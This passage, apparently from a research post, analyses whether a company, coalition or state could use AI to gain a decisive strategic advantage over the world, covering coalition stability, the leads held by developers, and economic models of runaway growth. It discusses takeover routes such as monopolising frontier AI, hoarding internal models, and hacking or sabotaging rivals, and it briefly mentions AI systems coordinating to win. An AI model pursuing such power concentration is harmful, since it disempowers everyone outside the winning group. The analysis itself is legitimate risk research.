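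This fear of further splits deters only people who dread losing everything more than they value a chance of gaining a great deal. Suppose that a second split is certain and that chance decides who ends up in the majority. Each of the 51 then has a 26 in 51 chance of getting a 26th of the economy, so their average share is one 51st, the same as without the second split. The average is also the same if the splits continue until only two people are left. Someone who cared only about their average share would therefore still join the 51.

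Foresight could also make the first coalition larger instead of preventing it. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) considers societies in which nobody can make binding political promises. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any alternative and must be self-enforcing, meaning that no group within it can secede and become the new ruling coalition.

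We can apply these conditions to groups of equal actors. A group of two is stable because neither member has a majority. A group of three is unstable because two members can exclude the third and remain stable themselves. A group of four is stable because it takes three members to exclude one, and one of those three would be excluded next, so that member should refuse to take part. Groups of five, six or seven are unstable because four of their members form a stable majority, but groups of eight, 16, 32 and 64 are stable.

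By this reasoning, 64 of Davidson's 100 people could exclude the other 36 and then stay together. If their shares differed very slightly, so that one of any two people could outgrow the other, the stable number would be 63. Fear of the next split would therefore protect only 12 or 13 of the 49 people whom a bare majority would have excluded. The calculation assumes that everyone can work out who would be excluded later, which real governments and companies usually can't.

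Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of setting a precedent might not stop a bloc or a country from outgrowing the rest. The simplest is that its members might accept the risk, just as people who stage a coup accept that others may later oust them in the same way. The calculation of average shares supports him, since joining doesn't take much recklessness. Overconfidence would make joining even more likely, because all 51 members could expect to be among the final 26, although 25 of them would be wrong.

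His second reason is ideology. If a bloc of democracies outgrew the authoritarian states, its members might reasonably expect that no smaller group among them would find an equally inspiring cause that excluded the others. This is persuasive if the ideology clearly separates members from outsiders and no comparable difference divides the members. Democracy may not do that for long, because members can accuse one another of not being truly democratic, and an election can bring an authoritarian government to power in a founding member. An ideology also limits who can join, so it won't help if its supporters have only 40 percent of the world economy.

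The members might also use AI to make credible commitments never to split again. A majority of them would have to be unable to cancel the commitment, since otherwise the 26 who wanted to leave would cancel it. But if 51 actors can bind themselves in this way, all 100 can presumably bind themselves against a takeover, and the 49 who expect to be excluded have a strong reason to propose this. Commitment technology could therefore produce either a lasting majority takeover or a lasting agreement against one, depending on which group used it first.

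Davidson's remaining reason is that the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds this and ideology the most compelling of the four. It is a good answer for a country that firmly controls its territory, but an alliance of countries has no government above it to prevent a split. Even within one country, a faction can exclude everyone else without seceding, by taking over the government. Davidson suggests that a small group that had staged a coup might be especially determined to outgrow the rest of the world. Such a group would also gain more from seizing a government strong enough to prevent a split.

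### Four ways to restrict the concept

To answer Grace, we could restrict the concept so that it no longer applies to everyone except one. We could count only minimal winning coalitions, only groups whose members can coordinate, only groups that started small, or only groups that a few people control. The table applies each restriction to five groups, all of which we assume have enough power to win.

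| Group | Minimal | Can coordinate | Started small | Few in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except one person | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| A tiny developer whose AI overpowers everyone | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Four small developers, when any three would be enough | excluded | counts | counts | counts |
| A large democracy whose voters support a takeover | counts | counts | excluded | excluded |
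| Just enough AI systems to win, which act alike without any agreement | counts | excluded | counts | excluded |

All four restrictions exclude Grace's example and keep the case that worries her most. But each also excludes a group we would have good reason to fear.

Counting only minimal winning coalitions, which have no surplus members, still leaves about 10²⁹ candidates when there are 100 equal actors and a threshold of 51. This restriction also favours fragile groups. Conspirators who expect bribery or desertion would recruit more allies than they need to win, and the stable group of 64 has 13 more members than the minimum. William Riker's 1962 conjecture that political coalitions tend to be only as large as they need to be to win would be a poor assumption about people planning something as dangerous as a takeover of the world.

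Grace's remark suggests requiring a small starting size. A project that spends a billion dollars a year amounts to about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 16 times to reach half of it. A country with an eighth of the world economy would have to double only twice. A takeover by the project would therefore need much more explanation than one by the country. Another participant in the discussion objected that the country could be just as dangerous. If AI let one state do something comparable to Britain's colonisation of much of the world in the nineteenth century, the state's large starting size would be little comfort.

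Size is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo pointed out that Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. But Cortés led a much larger force if we include the local allies who fought alongside him. The starting date matters too, because a developer that was tiny at its founding may be enormous by the time it builds the AI that concerns us.

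Requiring a small controlling group usefully focuses the concept on how few people would decide everyone else's future. It would count a large state after a coup, which a limit on starting size would exclude. But it would leave out a majority that oppresses a minority without a small group in charge. If 51 percent of humanity voted to take everything from the other 49 percent, the victims would be as badly off as if a few people had made the decision. It could also leave out a population of AI systems, which might have no leaders even if people were unable to stop it.

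The ability to coordinate is different, because it affects whether a group can use its power. Kokotajlo observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one, but they don't normally unite to do it. Carlsmith similarly treats the ability of AI systems to coordinate as a requirement for a coordinated takeover. However, requiring this ability excludes AI systems that win by acting alike without any agreement. Whether a group qualifies can also change quickly, since a common enemy or a new means of communication could organise a scattered majority within weeks.

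Even so, the definition should include this restriction. Only an agent can have a decisive strategic advantage, and people who can't choose a plan together are not an agent, however much they own. AI systems that act alike without agreement may be just as dangerous as an agent with the advantage, but preventing that danger requires looking for what makes them act alike, since there may be no conspiracy to break up. Starting size and the number of people in control are better described separately from the definition, because a large democracy and a tiny laboratory could both have the advantage but would call for very different precautions.

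## A single developer against the rest of the world

A company passes the tests for being one agent more easily than a coalition or an economy does. But it might never be strong enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because even the largest AI developer is a very small part of the world.

### From 10,000-fold to 180-fold

In his 2014 contribution to Grace's post, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the technology makes up for the group's smaller size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he thought conceivable but unlikely.

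The figure is too favorable to the team. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. Christiano acknowledged this in the comments and added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Matching everyone else's output would take a 100,000-fold gain.

To reach half of world output, such a team would need the 16 or so doublings mentioned earlier. Grace objected that starting the argument with a project three doublings from dominance leaves out most of what needs explaining, namely how the project got through the earlier doublings.

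AI developers have since covered part of the distance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If we take world output to be about $120 trillion a year, the sums become:

- Revenue at an annual rate: 4 × $17 billion = $68 billion.
- Share of world output: $68 billion ÷ $120 trillion, or about 0.06 percent.
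- Gain needed to reach a tenth of world output, as in Christiano's example: $12 trillion ÷ $68 billion, or about 180-fold.
- Gain needed to reach half of world output: $60 trillion ÷ $68 billion, or about 880-fold, which is just under ten doublings.

These figures overstate the company's size relative to the world economy, because much of its revenue goes to the firms that supply its chips, electricity and data centres, and world output counts only the value each firm adds. If suppliers take half, the company needs one more doubling than these figures imply. Christiano was also writing about productivity, meaning what a team gets out of a given budget. A company that spends 68 times as much as his imaginary team and earns 68 times as much is no more productive.

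However, frontier developers' revenue has been growing very fast. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the early part of 2026. An 880-fold increase would take almost six years at the slowest of those rates and a little over three at the fastest. This isn't a forecast, because Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, and the company would have to be doing a large part of the world's work long before its revenue approached $60 trillion. But ten doublings are much easier to imagine than 16, particularly when the industry's revenue has recently doubled two or three times a year.

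### Is income the right measure?

Kokotajlo used the example of Cortés to argue that income is a poor guide to who can take over what. Grace agreed that income isn't the same as power, but she thought the two were closer in the modern world, where so much is for sale. She also doubted that AI companies had a larger share of the world's military strength than of its spending.

A company might not need to control half of the world economy to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion of Christiano's estimate, diegocaleiro suggested that control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, could be enough, and that a project could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant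 firm's assets than to let the firm seize other people's.

Christiano thought a sudden change in what is valuable was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. That is a 9,000-fold gain, close to his original figure, and the company would not have to build anything to get it. But the change has to be a surprise. If investors expect it, they bid up the price of researchers and computers beforehand, and the company shares the gain with everyone who bought in. Christiano considered the scenario unlikely, and thought clearer communication about AI would make it even less likely.

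### Thirty years ahead of everyone else

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument concerned technology rather than size. He assumed, as Christiano expected, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, with no sudden breakthrough in one laboratory. Even then, he put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo began with a thought experiment about states, in which the whole of Germany in 1939 arrives in 1910. He believed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state would have had a 400-point Elo lead over the entire world of 30 years earlier. In chess, which uses the Elo system to rate players, a player with that lead wins about nine games in ten.

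One reader replied that the German tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States lost politically to opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989. Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong about Germany. The 30-year figure is therefore a guess, and it depends on what the advanced side can bring with it and what it wants to achieve.

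If technology advances s times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 ÷ s years covers as much progress as a 30-year lead did then. The leader needs three years at ten times that pace, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at a hundred times. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's argument had moved from countries to companies. A country that is 30 years ahead has better factories, railways, ships and guns than its opponents, but a company with the same lead may be based in a country no more advanced than its neighbours. The fair comparison is therefore with a single company sent back 30 years. A chip designer who arrived in 1996 with today's blueprints would find no factory able to make the chips. The commenter thought that Kokotajlo's conclusion still held, but this difference makes it much harder to turn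 a lead in AI into military power quickly. Another participant recalled that in the age of battleships a superior design gave little lasting advantage, because every country with suitable shipyards switched to the new type and the arms race started again.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish each one for everyone to use or hoard it for themselves. If the world has published 1,000 ideas, project A has hoarded 100 and project B has hoarded 10, then A can use 1,100 ideas and B only 1,010. A has this lead even though it may have made a small fraction of all the discoveries. If having more ideas also makes research faster, A's lead grows.

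Leaks would reduce a single developer's lead, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would become 10 to 100 times as frequent, since people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which he attributed to entire economies leaking much more than a single project does.

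In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading developer starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years of progress at the earlier pace, although his post gives 15 to 150. Using the lower figures, the developer reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

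### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote that he had since found a more serious mistake, which none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas, which is the number of discoveries that a project has and its rival lacks, with a lead in time, which is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

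Suppose first that nobody publishes anything, each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the rival is a year behind the leader. Over two years, the leader goes from 100 ideas to 400 and the rival from 50 to 200. The lead grows from 50 ideas to 200, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they are still three seconds apart at full speed.

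In practice, projects learn a great deal from public research. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. In the following example, the leader starts three years ahead, and all research then runs ten times as fast for a year.

| | At the ordinary pace | After a year at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| New public ideas per year | 90 | 900 |
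| New ideas the leader hoards per year | 10 | 100 |
| New ideas the rival hoards per year | 9 | 90 |
| Lead in ideas | 297 | 307 |
| Lead in time | 297 ÷ 99 = 3 years | 307 ÷ 990 = 0.31 years |

The leader has ten more secrets than before, but the rival now picks up 990 ideas a year instead of 99 and could catch up completely in under four months.

Kokotajlo originally argued that the lead a developer needs gets shorter as progress speeds up, while he assumed that the lead it has would stay the same length. Measured in ideas, the lead it needs doesn't shrink. A 30-year lead at the ordinary pace is 30 × 99 = 2,970 ideas, and a three-year lead at ten times the pace is 3 × 990 = 2,970. The total is the same at a hundred times the pace. The leader in the example has about a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo likened keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff to stretching a three-year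 lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

Whether a developer can do that depends mainly on how much of the world's research it does. At ten times the ordinary pace, the leader in the example gains only ten ideas a year on its rival, so it would need well over 200 years. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, it would still need about 27 years.

Kokotajlo thought that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that 100 new ideas appear each year at the ordinary pace, and that the leader hoards 30, the rival hoards 9 and the other 61 become public. The leader then gains 91 ideas a year and the rival gains 70, so the lead grows by 21. If the leader starts three years ahead, which is 210 ideas, and needs a lead of 2,100, it gets there in nine years at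 ten times the ordinary pace, or in about eleven months at a hundred times. His guess is therefore reasonable for a very fast takeoff but doubtful for one at the slow end of his range.

These calculations leave out the boost to the leader's speed from having more ideas, and the chance that the rival will erode its lead by rediscovering some of its secrets. They also assume that all ideas are equally useful, but a company could be level with its rivals in most fields and far ahead in one that matters a great deal, such as hacking.

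Kokotajlo concluded that his argument had been wrong and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite view. The more widely a takeoff is spread across the world, the harder it is for anyone to keep a useful lead. He still thought a decisive strategic advantage more likely now than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does. A leading project can also attract the best staff and lobby for rules that slow its competitors. He did not know whether these factors would be enough.

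### Selling against hoarding

Christiano argued in 2019 that a company lets others use its inventions because they pay for them, and it can spend that money on making more. A company that hoards its inventions has less to spend than its competitors, so it buys fewer computers, falls behind and eventually has fewer inventions as well. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could come to dominate by selling products and would not need to hoard.

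Kokotajlo accepted this for the long run but said that rich backers can keep a project going in the short run. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He also doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling products, because a company that successful would attract attention and then face taxes, imitators or nationalisation.

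Rapid growth makes it harder for a hoarding project to rely on backers. If spending on AI starts at $100 billion a year and doubles every year, a backer that can afford $10 billion a year pays for a tenth of the industry's work at the start but only an eightieth three years later. Kokotajlo came to accept this point during the discussion. A hoarding project would still have the most secrets, but its lead would shrink as its share of the funding shrank, unless a government funded the project from taxes on the growing economy.

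Much of the disagreement was about what drives progress in AI. Kokotajlo emphasised a few gifted people talking face to face, an advantage a company can keep to itself, while Christiano emphasised computing power, energy and data, which cost money. Christiano pointed out that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. A project that merely had more than any single rival could extend its lead only if size brought enormous benefits, and in that case it would be strange that investors hadn't already combined their money in one project.

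Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. Google earns money from its search engine while keeping the details of its algorithms secret. This is the best answer to Christiano's objection, because it lets a company earn money from its technology without sharing it, and it resembles how the leading developers do business today. Their customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and they never see its weights.

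The method can still leak information to competitors, who can train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations that a competitor had done this through ordinary paid access. In his Forethought essay, Davidson adds that even an advertisement can help rivals. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer, and he believes this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

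A more cautious company could sell its second-best model and use the best one only for its own research. In a 2025 discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo predicted that the first company with superintelligent AI would do this. The plan works as long as the second-best model is better than anything the company's rivals sell. If rivals are close behind, the company has to choose between releasing its best model and losing customers.

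Grace doubted that developers would agonise over whether to sell or hoard what they develop. She expected one option to be obviously better when the time came, but thought we don't yet know which. She gave the example of the inventor of writing, who could reasonably have seen it as a way to improve ever faster, but should probably not have kept it secret to seize power alone.

### Nine months to outgrow the world

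Even a company with the best AI and plenty of customers would lack most of what an economy needs, such as factories, machines and mines. In an appendix to his essay, Davidson works out how one company might acquire them.

A single developer would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, and then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. While the monopoly lasted, the developer would control almost all of the world's mental labour, counting quality as well as quantity. It would have to use that time to gain more physical capital than everyone else combined.

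It could not simply buy what it needed. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, and buying half of that at $1 trillion a year would take two centuries. He therefore imagines robots and factories that build more robots and factories. He generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, the company has 2ⁿ trillion dollars' worth after n months:

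| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's capital, in trillions of dollars | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 | 512 |

The company passes $400 trillion during the ninth month. This result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If doubling took two months, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months, less than 6 percent of what the rest of the world has. Davidson's own estimate of the doubling time just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, was about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion.

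Davidson thought it plausible but unlikely that a company would succeed. It would need a strong monopoly and extraordinarily fast robot factories. It would also have to keep the government from intervening, even though the government could see that the company was gaining industrial power it might convert into military power. A company can refuse sales that would help others catch up more easily than a country can, because a country's firms compete to make those sales.

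He later revised the appendix in the company's favour. He decided that the relevant moment is the end of a software intelligence explosion, rather than the point when the company first has AGI. In such an explosion, AI rapidly improves AI software without needing better chips. By the end of it, the company would have far more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so a doubling time of a month would be less far-fetched.

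In the discussion that followed, Davidson described a case he considered more plausible, in which the developer has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps falling. To pass $400 trillion, the capital would have to grow 1,600-fold in six months, which takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one every 17 days on average. He said he would still bet against it. One participant pointed out that the original version could be slightly easier. If the pace of growth doubled with every three doublings, the first doubling could take 2.4 months and all nine would still fit into about nine months.

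Existing companies are another obstacle. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. It could demand a large share of the profits for its help, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expected a company with superintelligent AI to get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or hiring away its staff and suppliers. Davidson replied that such firms keep their secrets on computers with no internet connection and in people's heads, and that replacing ASML would take many months, too long for a company with a nine-month deadline.

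### How far ahead is the leader in 2026?

The research group Epoch AI tracks the capabilities of leading models with the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. According to figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap in months was:

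5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3

If progress is now twice as fast, the gap was worth only about two months. In the event, it lasted for even less time. On 17 November, eight days after the release of Fable 5.2, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The best score usually takes 4.3 months to rise by five points, but a particular rival could take less time if it already has an almost finished model of its own. For a lead of 4.3 months to equal 30 years of industrial progress, technology would have to advance about 84 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. For a lead of eight days, the figure is almost 1,400 times. Davidson's company needs a monopoly that lasts for months, and no developer had one in November 2026, at least among public models.

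Small differences on the index mean little. Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 instead of 169 in another Epoch AI publication, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That three-point difference equals two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The ranking also changes with the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a different set of tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

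Hong's comparison used tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on the index. An intelligence explosion would depend on programming and research rather than on average performance across many subjects, so two developers with the same overall score could be in quite different positions to start one.

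METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

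The effect on Anthropic's lead depends on whether its rivals are speeding up too. Suppose two developers start level, and one improves by 28 points a year while the other continues at 14. After a year the faster developer is 14 points ahead, and the slower one needs another year to reach the faster one's current score. If both improve by 28 points a year, an existing five-point gap stays at five points but shrinks in time from 4.3 months to about two. This is the same reasoning as Kokotajlo's correction, applied to index points instead of ideas.

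The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic is accelerating more than other developers. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic is accelerating more, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests. OpenAI's quick reply to Fable 5.2 suggests that Anthropic is not the only developer accelerating, although a single pair of releases is weak evidence.

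The acceleration could also build on itself. If it does, Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A lead of a few months might then be worth much more than it is now, but only if rivals didn't accelerate at the same time.

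### What unreleased models hide

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not assess Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Anthropic instead released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use.

Two companies with equally capable public models may have internal models that are far from equal. If one company's internal model is five months ahead of its best public model and the other's is one month ahead, the first company leads by four months. It could use its better model to speed up its research while its rivals, and any government that relied on public tests, believed the race was even. METR saw internal data on some unreleased models, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

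METR's work also gives a real example of hoarding. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sellers of AI services can evidently hoard ideas too, as Wei Dai expected. Outsiders can't tell how many months those ideas are worth, and METR reports that even its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

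Anthropic's public statements were also firmer than its private ones. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

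In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. That delay is nearly as long as the time a five-point lead on the index represents, so a developer could gain such a lead and lose it before the public heard about it.

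## A coalition of laboratories or states

If one developer gets ahead, the others can pool their resources and try to overtake it. Such a coalition can stop the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but a coalition strong enough to do that may gain the advantage itself.

### Keeping discoveries from the leader

In 2019 Kokotajlo doubted that trailing projects could stop a leader by forming a coalition. In his model the leader can use whatever others publish, so the coalition would have to keep its discoveries from the leader. Publishing them, or selling products that revealed them, would help the leader keep its lead.

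A coalition could try to embargo the leader, but almost every business that used the coalition's technology would have to take part. Kokotajlo thought that a coalition able to enforce such an embargo would have enough political power to annex the leader or shut it down. A weaker coalition would have to rely on secrecy. Since a loose network of laboratories could not keep out spies or prevent leaks, he expected the members to put a few people in control, such as the companies' chief executives and boards.

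Kokotajlo thought a coalition of laboratories or states would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He expected some projects to ally, but thought the likely result was two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. This would keep any one of them from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but two of them could merge and upset the balance.

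Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, and he asked why the leader could spy on the coalition more easily than the coalition could spy on the leader. One possible reason is that trade exposes secrets, but he doubted that the protection gained by not trading would usually outweigh the lost benefits of trade. A leader that couldn't spy on everyone else would have to buy their technology, as other companies do, and sell something to pay for it.

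Kokotajlo replied that a coalition covering much of the world contains many people and groups, some of whom will leak or sell secrets. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that 1,000 people all keep it for the year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about one in 22,000.

Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason to expect large coalitions to leak, but a coalition may not need secrecy if it controls something that, unlike an idea, the leader can't copy. A coalition that owned the chip factories could publish all its research and still hold the leader back by refusing to sell it chips. Enforcing export controls would matter more to it than keeping secrets, and it would have less reason to put a few people in charge. The strength of Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on whether ideas or computing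 power matter more to progress in AI, which he and Christiano also disagreed about.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about states. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth sped up. Kokotajlo thought a decisive strategic advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved than if a company acted alone.

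### How a larger bloc could outgrow a smaller one

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson describes how a country or bloc might gain the advantage without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence to break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. He represents this with the equation:

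Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is time, and k measures the strength of the feedback. The equation follows if the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

Suppose that two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, that k is 0.01, and that they neither trade with nor copy each other. When t = 1.5:

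- Larger bloc: 60 ÷ (1 − 0.01 × 60 × 1.5) = 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600.
- Smaller bloc: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.01 × 40 × 1.5) = 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

The larger bloc's share of total output has risen from 60 percent to about 86 percent. By t = 1.6, its output is 1,500 and the smaller bloc's is 111, which gives the larger bloc a 93 percent share.

The equation should treat countries that trade extensively with one another as a single economy, because they share the inputs that drive growth. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries continued to trade with one another, the equation would compare an economy with 25 percent of world output to one with 75 percent. With the same value of k, the American share would fall to 10 percent by t = 1. Other countries could therefore stop the United States from outgrowing them just by trading among themselves.

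To win in this way, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already produce that much. A single country might reach that share through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

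No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that it might reduce everyone's output to a third. The larger side would still be ahead, and it could use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that let it extend its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually. He considers the loss bearable when growth is very fast. But cutting both economies to a third in his equation also makes the process take three times as long. The blocs of 60 and 40 would reach the 86 percent split at t = 4.5 instead of 1.5, which would give the smaller bloc more time to copy technology, find allies or attack.

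A bloc that pulled ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so far more is available in space. Davidson suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could take 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and would then keep its lead even after other countries had caught up in technology.

### Diffusion and discipline within a bloc

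Davidson's main doubt about his argument is that followers can copy what leaders had to discover. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. If the smaller bloc in the example could copy enough to grow as fast as the larger one, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

He tentatively expects a great deal of copying even if the United States leads in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI systems might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide the instructions, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

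To prevent copying, a bloc would have to forbid sales that made its own members richer. Suppose a bloc has ten equal members, and one can earn $10 billion by selling advanced robots to an outsider. The sale costs the bloc $30 billion in lost advantage, or $3 billion per member. The seller still gains $7 billion overall, while the other nine together lose $27 billion. Every member has the same incentive to sell. A national government can ban such sales by its own companies, but the bloc relies on ten governments to do so.

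Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip export controls and so outgrow authoritarian states. A shared ideology might help them resist the temptation to make profitable sales or to split up later. He is unsure how much effort it would take to stop technology from spreading, or how much effort a government would make.

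### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's bloc pulls ahead because it is larger, whereas *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a bloc that does so because it started earlier. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. This definition does not require the leader to be able to force anyone to obey.

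The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also track other capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's head start is over, two equations describe the quality gap x and the deployment gap z:

- Yearly change in x = λₓx + βz
- Yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

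β measures how much the experience of using AI improves it, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The two λs show how each gap would change on its own, and they are negative if followers tend to catch up. Suppose that both λs are −0.2 and both gaps start at 1. If β and ρ are 0.1, each gap initially changes by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 a year, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are 0.3, each gap grows by 0.1 a year, even though the follower copies just as quickly as before. In general, a lead grows when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. It also grows if λₓ is positive, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

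Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of three to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start and fast investment.

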